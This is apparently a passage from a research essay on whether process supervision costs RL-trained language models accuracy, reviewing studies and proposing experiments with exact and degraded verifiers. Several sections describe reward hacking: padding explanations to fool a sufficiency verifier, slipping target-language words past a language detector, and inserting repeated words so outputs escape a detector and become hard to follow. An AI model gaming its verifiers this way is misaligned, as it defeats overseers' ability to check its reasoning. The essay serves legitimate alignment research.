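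All arms should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same problems. If the marked-step arms need a warm-up on formatted solutions, the outcome-only arm should have it too. The checkpoint also has to be good enough for outcome rewards to work. Hou's model scored 18.3% with three worked examples in the prompt but only 0.08% with none. At 0.08%, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so outcome-only training would make almost no progress. A process-supervised arm might still earn credit for steps and score much higher, but that would be a learning gain.

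The stopping rule can also shift the result by several points. In Hou's two longer runs, one model peaked at 55.3% and finished 3.3 points lower, while the other did best at its final step. The ranking of methods may also depend on the rule. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a comparison in which one method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps, which the first method had not completed. A plan written beforehand should fix the training budget, which checkpoint counts and how to treat crashed runs.

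The comparison should also specify the answer grader and use the same one for every arm's final evaluation, whatever reward the arm was trained on. Hou's early scripts reused the training reward for validation, so the runs rewarded for format appeared to be almost 100% accurate throughout.

### How many problems and how many seeds

Even a perfectly fair comparison may be too imprecise to settle anything. Suppose two arms both have a true accuracy of 76%, and the team tests each on 1,319 separate problems. The 95% interval for the difference extends either way by

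1.96 × √(2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,319) ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 percentage points. A measured gap of 2 points would be compatible with no tax, and a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a tax of 3. To claim that the tax is too small to matter, a team needs the whole interval to lie below its threshold. With a threshold of one point, even a measured gap of exactly zero would need about 14,000 problems per arm.

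Testing both models on the same problems narrows the interval, because hard problems then lower both scores. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of problems, the interval shrinks to about 2.1 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would still take almost 6,000 problems, more than four times as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

These intervals describe two particular trained models. Training the same arm again with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the data and the sampled attempts, gives a different model. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the team trains one model per arm, the 3.3-point interval widens to roughly 5.3. More test problems won't remove this part of the uncertainty because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, testing on 200 questions is not the same as doing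 200 training runs.

Verma gives a formula for the number of seeds that each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point difference takes 44 and a 2-point difference takes 99. Few teams can run that many, but σ is often smaller. When Hou trained four variants of the algorithm with two seeds each, the results for each pair of seeds differed by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. If σ is 1 point, the formula gives 4 seeds per arm for a 2-point difference and 16 for a 1-point difference, though it somewhat underestimates the number needed when n is very small. A pilot with several seeds of the outcome-only arm is a good way to estimate σ before the full experiment.

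Other recent estimates are less reassuring than Hou's. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that the variance between training runs is roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) puts its smallest detectable effect near 3 points after including the variation between two control seeds. Changing only the seed may not be enough, because in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the choice of training data and other differences between runs. A careful design therefore draws several sets of training problems and trains every arm on each set with matching seeds.

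### What earlier comparisons held equal

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early comparison, found little difference in accuracy. Both arms started from the same 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and were trained on GSM8K. The process arm learned to imitate human-written solutions. The outcome arm sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated this. With a majority vote over 96 attempts per problem, the process arm got 22.3% of test answers wrong and the outcome arm 23.5%. With a learned outcome reward model (ORM) to help choose the answer, the error rates were 14.8% and 16.6%.

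Both arms used the same base model, the same test set and the same number of attempts at test time. They differed in training algorithm, training compute and labels. The outcome arm had one to four tokens of labels per question, and the process arm had hundreds. In their reinforcement learning runs, Uesato and colleagues also kept whichever of five training rounds had the lowest test error, which gave the outcome arm a small advantage. Test-set noise is about 3 points either way, so the majority-vote result is consistent with anything from a tax of 2 points to a gain of more than 4. The arms differed more clearly in their reasoning than in their answers. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome arm's and 11.4% of the process arm's.

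Three further runs are closer to the experiment that the legibility tax calls for. All began from the imitation model and continued with reinforcement learning:

| Training signal | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, majority of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% |

Training with the PRM appears to give results 3.2 points worse than training with the ORM when the model gets one attempt, but no worse when it gets 96, so the comparison depends on the budget at use. PRM training is no worse than final-answer training with either number of attempts. The ORM is a poor example of pure outcome supervision, since its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels only 77%. The PRM wasn't purely process-supervised either, because the team initialised it from the ORM.

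The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear win for process supervision at OpenAI. When verifiers had to choose the best of many sampled solutions, the best PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, beating both an ORM and majority voting. But the two verifiers had very different training data. The PRM learned from 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, most of them wrong but convincing, while the ORM learned from a set about ten times as large that did not overlap with the PRM's.

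Lightman and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a smaller experiment in which every verifier was trained on the same solutions. One group of verifiers learned from step labels and another from whole-solution labels, both supplied by the researchers' large PRM. A third group learned from labels based on a check of the final answer. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so that labelling steps would have taken humans about as much work as labelling whole solutions. The verifiers trained on step labels did best at every data size, with three seeds per condition. This is good evidence that step labels train better verifiers. The researchers suggested that Uesato and colleagues had found a tie because they had so few step labels.

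Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", but they never used reinforcement learning from either verifier to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their verifiers only picked from finished solutions, which does not train the model to write more checkable ones. Their result is therefore compatible with the 20-point loss that Kirchner and colleagues later measured in a trained prover.

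In a small study, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained policies with both kinds of reward. All arms used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, GSM8K, and the same settings, including 580 updates. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
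|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |

Process-only training scored 10 points higher, a tax of −10. The combined arms can be a misleading substitute, because their results range from a tax of about 4 points to a gain of 7, depending on the weight. The process-only lead is well outside the test-set noise of ±3.7 points, but each arm was run only once. If scores varied by 5 points across seeds, as in Verma's example, chance could produce a gap that large. Palandye and colleagues call the difference indicative rather than statistically confirmed.

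The process-only model may also have been no more checkable. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of its solutions counted as logically valid, against 40% for the outcome-only model, and its solutions differed more from the reference length. The reward compared steps with one reference solution, so a valid alternative solution could earn nothing, while extra steps could still earn credit. The result suggests a large learning gain for a small model early in training. A format control, separate tuning for each arm and several seeds would show how much of the 10 points came from the step reward.

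## Remove verifier error by using tasks whose steps can be checked exactly

While a verifier can reject valid work, as the one in Palandye and colleagues' study could, either account can explain a loss of accuracy. If a program judges every supervised claim correctly, the verifier-error cost is zero, and the equation for the tax loses a term:

measured tax = constraint cost − learning gain + training artefacts

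A tax that remains after long training and fair tuning would then refute the weak-verifier account for that task, because verifier mistakes couldn't explain it. Finding no tax is weaker evidence, since the step reward might also help the model learn, which could hide a tax. It also means little unless the outcome-only model breaks the constraint and the process-supervised model meets it. If both models write correct steps, the step reward has nothing to change, and if neither does, the experiment hasn't tested whether writing correct steps lowers performance.

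A check is exact only relative to a ground truth, so the important details in each study are which claims the program checked and where its correct answers came from.

### Checking a chess model's claims against an engine

The most direct test so far comes from *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method called Verifiable Process Supervision. The model reads a chess position, discusses some candidate moves and names the best one. A program can't easily check free prose about chess, so the team first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. Each analysis covers three candidate moves and says whether a move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how many pawns the resulting advantage is worth, how likely the player is to win, and how play would probably continue. The fixed layout lets the program find each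 claim by simple pattern matching.

During reinforcement learning, the program compares these claims with the rules of chess and with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Claims about captures and checks are either right or wrong, but numerical claims can earn partial credit. A stated win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and none if it is more than 10 points off, and credit falls linearly in between. If the engine gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim earns about half credit. A missing claim earns nothing. The last of the seven scores depends on whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

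The total reward is

format + move quality + λ × weighted average of the claim scores

with λ set to 1. The weights shift during training towards the claims that the model still gets wrong. The weight on recognising checks fell from one-seventh to 0.05 within 20 steps, while the weight on predicting the continuation reached 0.24 by step 300. Move quality comes from a small neural network that estimates the chance of winning after the move, so the outcome reward is not exact, although both arms use the same one.

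The outcome-only arm started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same reward without the claim scores, so it also controls for format. Kim and colleagues ran this comparison on four models in chess and a similar one on GSM8K, where the program checks each piece of arithmetic and whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Model and task | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with claim scores | Consistency, outcome only | Consistency, with claim scores |
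|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 53.4% | 53.6% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 54.1% | 54.5% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, chess | 54.6% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, chess | 51.4% | 52.2% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, GSM8K | 72.1% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 95.8% |

In chess, consistency is the share of positions in which the chosen move has the highest stated win rate. In GSM8K, it is the share of answers that match the model's own conclusion.

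Accuracy with the claim scores ranged from 0.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher than without them. With 1,000 test puzzles, a tax of a few points could go undetected in any single row, but six near-ties are hard to reconcile with a tax close to the 20 points that Kirchner and colleagues measured. The comparison is also nearly fair on compute, since a training step took about 630 seconds with the claim scores and 610 without, although these times exclude the engine's analysis, which the team ran beforehand.

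Outcome-only training broke the constraint. In the 4B model, the average error in stated win rates reached 100 percentage points, which is the penalty the evaluation imposes for a missing claim, so the model had apparently stopped stating win rates. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B got 65.8% of its arithmetic claims right after outcome-only training and 90.5% after training with the claim scores.

The process-supervised models only partly met the constraint, though. The 8B Qwen model's win rates were still off by 21.8 points on average, and only 37.6% of the moves in its predicted continuations matched the engine's. On GSM8K, if errors were independent, a model that gets 90.5% of its arithmetic claims right would make at least one mistake in a third of solutions with four claims. So the experiment shows that rewarding true claims reduces accuracy little or not at all in these domains. It is still unknown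 how accuracy would change if every claim had to be true.

The model also may not need its written analysis to find the move. If it picks a move by pattern recognition and writes the analysis to fit, training can change the text without affecting the choice, and no tax will appear. Kim and colleagues tested this by editing the analysis. When they changed the ranking of the win rates, the process-supervised model switched moves in 93.6% of positions, and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. The text evidently affects the final move. But the reward had taught the model to name whichever move had the highest number, so it could still choose a move early, give it the highest win rate and repeat it at the end. Measuring accuracy without any written analysis would show how much the writing contributes.

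The team also trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as its process verifier instead of the exact checks. GPT-4o rated that model's reasoning at 2.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for the model trained with exact checks. The setup was well suited to testing whether a weak verifier causes a tax, but the comparison covers only reasoning quality.

### Rules for judging clinical trials

A study of medical evidence does compare the accuracy that results from different verifiers. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, which is how likely a flaw in a trial's design or reporting is to distort its results. Reviewers of medical research already follow a fixed procedure for this. To judge how a trial assigned patients to treatments, the model answers four questions in order:

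1. Does the article report how the assignment worked? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the sequence? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Do the groups look unbalanced at the start? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

The process reward gives credit for naming the right question at each step and for choosing the right answer to it. The outcome reward gives credit for the final rating. On CochraneForest, a test set of 1,846 judgements from systematic reviews, the same model and training algorithm gave these results:

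| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 32.9% |
| Final rating only | 81.5% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a prompted language model | 78.2% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a medical PRM | 76.8% |
| Final rating, plus the right questions | 83.1% |
| Final rating, plus the right questions and answers | 87.9% |
| Right questions and answers, without the final rating | 40.2% |

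The learned verifiers produced taxes of 3.3 and 4.7 points, while the rule-based one produced a gain of 6.4 points. The weak-verifier account predicts this pattern. The paper describes the learned verifiers as an improvement on outcome-only training, but its own figures contradict that. On two other test sets, the gain from rule-based scoring was smaller, at 2.1 and 3.9 points.

However, the rule-based scores are not fully exact, because the program only compares the model's answers with stored labels written by another language model, Llama 3.1 405B. Two master's students checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the labels correct. Each example has three or four labels, so they found only two or three errors, and the true error rate could be under 1% or above 10%.

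Llama also saw the correct final rating before it wrote the labels and was told to justify that rating. The prompted judge and the medical PRM apparently had no such help. The rule-based reward may therefore have carried more information about the answer as well as made fewer mistakes, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. An experimenter could separate them by giving the learned verifiers the final rating too, or by having experts label the steps without seeing it.

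The last row of the table is the closest any of these studies comes to a process-only arm on written reasoning, but its 41-point gap may not be a legibility tax. The reward formula has no term for whether the final rating follows from the steps, so removing the outcome reward left that last inference untrained. A simple check would be to apply the official rules to the model's step answers by program and see how often the resulting rating is right. If it is right about 88% of the time, the model had learned the reasoning and lacked only the final inference.

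Pronesti and colleagues also report that 89.5% of the best model's ratings followed from its own steps, and that 75.0% both followed and were correct. These figures can't all describe the same run on the same data, because if 87.9% of ratings were correct and 89.5% followed from the steps, at least 77.4% must have done both. The figures also don't show how often the outcome-only model's ratings followed from its steps. The study is good evidence about accuracy, but weaker evidence that process rewards made the reasoning easier to check.

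### Oracles that score moves and leave the reasoning free

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles for which a program, called an oracle, can work out good moves from any position. A 4-billion-parameter model played three games. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, the oracle searches for the shortest solution. The Sudoku oracle has the solution and favors cells whose values are already determined by the numbers on the board. The Minesweeper oracle lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible clues and uses the list to calculate how likely each cell is to hide a mine.

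A move earned +1 if the oracle ranked it among the best, 0 if it was legal but not among the best, and −1 if it was illegal or unreadable. A wrong number in Sudoku also earned −1. The process-supervised arm received no bonus for solving the puzzle.

| Game | Solved by the oracle | Solved after outcome-only training | Solved after oracle step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 100% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
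| Sudoku | 100% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 78.6% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, but the oracle never read it. The rewards therefore put no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning checkable, and the results provide almost no evidence about how much performance a model loses under that constraint. They do measure the learning gain, which reached 52 points in Sudoku. A gain that large could easily hide a loss of 5 or 10 points from the constraint in an experiment that also supervised the reasoning.

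Some of the gain comes from how the team collected attempts. At each position, the model proposed four moves and the program played one of the highest-scoring ones, which steered training towards positions on the way to a solution. Without this selection, the Sokoban score was 22.6%, so the step rewards account for about 10 of the 16 points. The conditions produced equal numbers of responses at the first move but not over whole games. The published spreads come from repeated tests of one trained model per condition, so they exclude variation between training runs.

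The oracle applies its criterion exactly, but the criterion rejects some steps that could still lead to a solution. In Sokoban, a harmless detour earns 0, the same as pushing a box into a corner it can never leave. In Sudoku, a correct number earns 0 if the oracle would have filled another cell first. A policy with a sound but unusual strategy would therefore lose reward even though the verifier had made no error. If the policy then lost accuracy, an experimenter might attribute the loss to a legibility tax when the badly chosen criterion had caused it.

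Oracle quality also matters, since flipping the labels of a fifth of legal moves cut Sokoban success from 28.4% to 14.6%. But an imperfect oracle can still be useful. On simulated customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues scored a model's actions against those of a stronger language model that could see hidden information about each task. Training with these scores gave 46.4% success on held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for outcome-only training, though there were only 23 such tasks.

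### Keeping the reasoning in one language

The language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is close to exact because it only counts words. The paper's reported loss of performance comes from a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate R1's outputs. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, while without it the model mixed languages more and more. Scores on the maths benchmark were comparable with and without the reward, and only the coding benchmark showed a slight drop. The result is a graph from one comparison, which is weak evidence for a tax that no verifier could remove.

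Other studies have found larger losses. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that mixes Chinese and English. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH problems with Chinese prompts by 5.6 points, but raised its accuracy on a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam. The researchers applied the restriction only when the model was answering and didn't train it to adapt, so the 5.6-point drop may overstate the lasting loss.

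Training on a language reward can lower accuracy as well. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gave a model an extra point when a language detector found that its reasoning was in the same language as the question. The model became more consistent in most languages but less accurate, especially in those with little training data. The paper also tested starting each response with a language-specific prefix instead of using the reward. Consistency reached 100% in ten languages, though not in Swahili, and accuracy fell only slightly. So at least part of the accuracy lost under the reward probably came from the training method.

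*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews earlier work that used prompts to control the language a model reasons in, and describes the same trade-off between auditable reasoning and accuracy. It adds that this control works only where the model can already sustain long reasoning in the target language. The lost accuracy therefore looks more like a training gap that more data could fill than an unavoidable result of making reasoning readable.

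A model can learn to exploit even a language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes M-Thinker, a model that earned one reward for passing an off-the-shelf language detector and another from a stronger model that judged its reasoning. M-Thinker learned to reason largely in Chinese and English while including enough words of the target language to pass. The detector was a fixed program, but it classified the response as a whole, so mixed-language reasoning could pass. Before calling a verifier exact, an experimenter should therefore read samples from late in training, when the policy has had time to find such gaps.

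### What a follow-up has to change

The most important change in the follow-up is to add an arm in which a solution with any invalid step earns no reward, even if its answer is correct. In the chess experiment, a model that always found the best move but made no true claims could still earn about half of the available reward, excluding points for format. Any arm that combines rewards for accuracy and truthfulness in this way can trade truthfulness for accuracy. The follow-up should also report accuracy together with the share of solutions that pass in full.

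The choice of task matters almost as much. Grade-school arithmetic and a four-question medical checklist leave little room for accurate strategies that don't fit a checkable form, because people designed the steps to lead to the answer. Chess leaves more room, since strong players often judge a position by intuition, but the fixed layout still determined which claims the model had to make. A better task would allow many solutions, and its checker would accept any valid one.

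New experiments should also vary model size. The policies in these experiments had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Small models may be unable to find solutions that a checker's format excludes, in which case both accounts would predict zero tax.

Experiments can keep supervised fine-tuning on a fixed layout, but they need the right controls. In chess, Qwen3-8B trained on outcomes alone reached 50.7% without this fine-tuning and 53.4% with it. The layout caused no visible loss, but the synthetic analyses also taught the model some chess, which could have hidden a loss. A control could fine-tune on the same positions and best moves without the analyses.

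Measuring human legibility requires a separate test but no change to the training. Kim and colleagues had a person rate 50 chess analyses for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and found that the ratings agreed well with those of a language model. These ratings measure how good the text seemed to a reader, but not whether the reader could tell a correct move from a wrong one. A follow-up could test this with the timed judging task that Kirchner and colleagues gave their contractors.

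### A test with formal proofs

Formal mathematics meets most of these requirements. In Lean, a proof assistant, the user states a theorem in a precise language and proves it with a series of commands called tactics. The tactics break the current goal into simpler ones until none remain. Lean checks the result mechanically and accepts any valid proof, however unusual.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a way to train a model on Lean's feedback, with one reward for the whole proof and further rewards for individual tactics. A first-error rule determines how the feedback is converted into tactic scores, because anything after a failed tactic depends on a goal that the proof never reached.

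Comparing whole-proof rewards with tactic rewards would not measure a legibility tax, though. A proof passes only if all its steps are valid, so models in both arms have to produce checkable work, and any difference between the arms is a learning gain or an artefact. The model in the outcome-only arm must be able to earn reward without writing a proof, which it can do on problems that ask for an answer.

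Take the question "What is the sum of the first n odd numbers?" A model could work out 1, 4 and 9 for the first three cases, guess n² and be right. To prove it, the model has to show that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² always gives (n + 1)². The experiment would train four arms from one checkpoint, after the same warm-up on Lean proofs:

| Arm | What the model writes | What earns reward |
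|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Free reasoning and an answer | A correct answer |
| Format control | An answer and a Lean proof | A correct answer, whether or not the proof passes |
| Whole proof | An answer and a Lean proof | A complete proof that the answer is correct |
| Scored tactics | An answer and a Lean proof | A complete proof, with some credit for valid tactics before the first error |

The whole-proof arm needs no answer key because Lean rejects any proof of a wrong answer. The fourth arm shows how much step feedback speeds up learning. Partial credit in that arm must be capped so the model can't keep collecting reward for valid but pointless tactics, like inserting "12 = 12" into Ana's sum.

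Three loopholes need closing before training. A person should check that each formal statement matches the original question. The answer has to take a simple form, such as a polynomial in n, or the model could restate the question as its answer. Lean also lets users leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder, so the reward program has to reject proofs that contain placeholders or newly assumed axioms.

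Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer-only arm gets 60% of answers right, the format control 57% and the whole-proof arm 50%, with complete proofs for 44%. Writing in Lean then accounts for 3 points of the tax, and requiring a valid proof accounts for another 7. The whole-proof arm's 50% includes 6 points of correct answers that the model failed to prove. A developer who accepts only proven answers would lose those too, for a total loss of 16 points.

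The loss might still come from poor training. To test this, the team can take the problems that only the answer-only arm solved and sample a thousand more proofs for each from the whole-proof model, within the same token limit. If any proof passes, the model could already produce a checkable solution to that problem, and more training would probably make it do so more often. Problems that remain unproved after both the extra sampling and longer training are the best candidates for a loss caused by the proof requirement itself. Finding hardly any would be strong evidence against the intrinsic account for formal proofs of that kind.

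A low legibility tax in Lean would not show that the tax is low for human readers. Lean can confirm by calculation, in a single tactic, that 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. A person who reads that line learns that the claim is true but doesn't see the repeating pattern of remainders that explains it. The follow-up should therefore also give readers a plain-language version of each proof, with errors planted in some, and record how often readers spot them.

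## Vary the verifier's strength by known amounts

Training with an exact verifier measures the tax only for a verifier that makes no mistakes. To learn how much mistakes add to the tax, an experimenter can introduce them in known amounts and retrain at each level, keeping the starting model, problems, token limit, compute and training settings the same. An exact verifier still scores every attempt so the team can measure true accuracy, but those scores are never used to train the policy.

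Both accounts predict that a worse verifier lowers accuracy, so only their predictions at low error can separate them. In an invented example, the outcome-only arm scores 80%, and arms trained with selection errors of 20%, 10% and 5% score 66%, 73% and 76.5%. Each halving of the error halves the tax, as the weak-verifier account predicts. If the last two arms had both scored 73%, the intrinsic account would look more likely. Fitting a curve to such results and extending it to zero error is a later step, which depends on having measured the selection error properly.

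Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, applied the design to verifier mistakes that occur naturally. Developers often train coding models on public problems and treat a program as correct if it passes the supplied tests. An earlier audit of two such collections found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accept at least one wrong program. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks in both arms, with the same seeds, settings and compute, and changed only the reward. Because these tests check outcomes, testing for a legibility tax would require the same experiment with a verifier that checks reasoning.

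### Seven ways to spoil an exact process verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the verifier's strength by known amounts. Its task uses gates, which are sets of rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A gate checks ten features of a request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains passwords, and then allows or blocks the request. A model with 4 billion parameters receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

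A program can work out exactly which features settled each decision because there are only 124,416 possible requests. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. The true reward depends on precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. It equals 2PR/(P + R), less penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its reward was 0.55.

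The team then damaged this verifier in seven ways, some at several strengths, and trained the model for 150 steps against each version. Before training, they measured each version's selection error on pairs of constructed explanations of known quality, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether each version was optimistic (scoring explanations above their true reward on average) or pessimistic (scoring them below it).

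| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Direction | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| 5% noise | Misreads whether a feature was cited | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to find the cited features | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |
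| 15% noise | As above, more often | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% noise | As above, more often still | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Checks only that the text states the right decision | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |

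Where the last column has two figures, they come from two training runs with different seeds. The selection errors come from an audit that used the same kind of gates as training. An earlier audit on one fixed gate found selection errors of 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, which is no better than chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier.

The model started at 0.731, measured on 96 requests to gates that it never trained on. Training with the exact reward raised this to an average of 0.871. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered it to 0.667 in the first run, although the verifier's own score was 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations, because citing nearly every feature is always sufficient and this verifier didn't penalize irrelevant ones. By the end of the two runs it was citing 7.5 and 8.6 features per explanation, compared with fewer than four under the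 exact reward. The explanations also used fewer words, so a monitor for long answers would have missed the problem.

The model generally ended up worse when the verifier's selection error was larger. It finished above 0.8 with every verifier whose error was below 0.1, and below its starting point with every verifier whose error was above 0.19. The outcome-only verifier had by far the largest selection error but did less harm than several others, because it rarely changed the model. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the attempts in a group earned the same score and the model stayed the same.

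To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to exact training:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that changed the model

The estimated β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps changed the model, so the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21. The measured damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula predicts less than half of the real damage.

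At a selection error of about 0.2, the losses were 0.193 and 0.223 with the pessimistic 15% noise, and 0.204 and 0.232 with the optimistic sufficiency verifier. The optimistic verifier has the larger β because it did nearly the same damage in fewer effective steps. In this set of runs, then, the direction of the errors made little difference to where the model ended up.

The kind of verifier error mattered more when the team repeated the experiment with different training software. The 15% noise now lowered performance by only 0.018 and 0.012, while the sufficiency verifier lowered it by 0.083 and 0.093 in the matching runs and the recall-only verifier by 0.122. The sufficiency verifier lowered performance in all ten of its repeat runs, but only by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including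 the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for it. The ranking of verifiers therefore seems more reliable than any estimate of how much a given error lowers performance. Someone who wants a dose-response curve has to measure all of its points, including the outcome-only baseline, with the same software and settings.

Unstable training can also look like damage from a noisy verifier. With an earlier recipe that did not limit the size of each update, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083, but one run with the exact verifier also collapsed, to 0.401. Without the exact-verifier run for comparison, a team might have blamed the whole collapse on noise.

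None of these numbers measures a legibility tax. The true reward measures how faithfully the model explains a decision it has already been given, so it has no problem to solve on which it could lose accuracy. The experiment shows that verifier errors can ruin the quality that process supervision is supposed to improve, which is one half of the weak-verifier account. To test the other half, a team could hide the decision from the model, make the rules complicated enough that an outcome-only model still gets some decisions wrong, and compare accuracy across the same set of verifiers.

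### Why the kind of error matters as well as the rate

Some studies find that reinforcement learning can work despite considerable verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and corrupted the test results at random. In their main experiment, they inverted the results of every attempt in a group at once, with a fixed probability. The model's average score was 0.890 without noise, stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by about two points at 30%.

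The calculation for Ana's change shows why. Attempt A had a training signal of +1 under outcome rewards, and inverting the group's rewards turns it into −1. If that happens 20% of the time, A's average signal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is weaker but still has the right sign. If it happens 50% of the time, the average is 0.

Plesner et al. say their estimates don't establish any general noise threshold, though Arunkumar et al. and Zhang both cite the work as showing that noise of up to 15% does little harm. There were only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. At 10% noise, corrupting individual attempts or individual tests did more harm than corrupting whole groups, because individual errors change which attempt in a group looks best.

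An error rate for outcomes can't be applied directly to steps either. In the gate experiment, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time means reading only about 20% of explanations (0.85¹⁰) entirely correctly. A step verifier with a fairly low error rate per step may therefore give most solutions at least one wrong score.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical model of random verifier errors, based on how often the verifier rejects correct work and how often it accepts wrong work. According to the summary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the outcome of training depends on the share of correct work accepted minus the share of wrong work accepted. If the difference is positive, errors slow learning but perfect performance is still possible. If it is negative, training collapses.

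Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a policy can learn to seek out or avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums with several decimal numbers. They first trained two models with an exact verifier, which raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%, and then built specific faults into the verifier.

Wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and eventually caught up. The researchers also had it reject every answer that a language detector classified as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that kept the detector from classifying its answers as English. Both still learned to do the sums. A verifier that wrongly rejects readable work can therefore push the policy toward text its overseer can't follow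 while barely reducing accuracy. An experiment that recorded only accuracy would show no tax.

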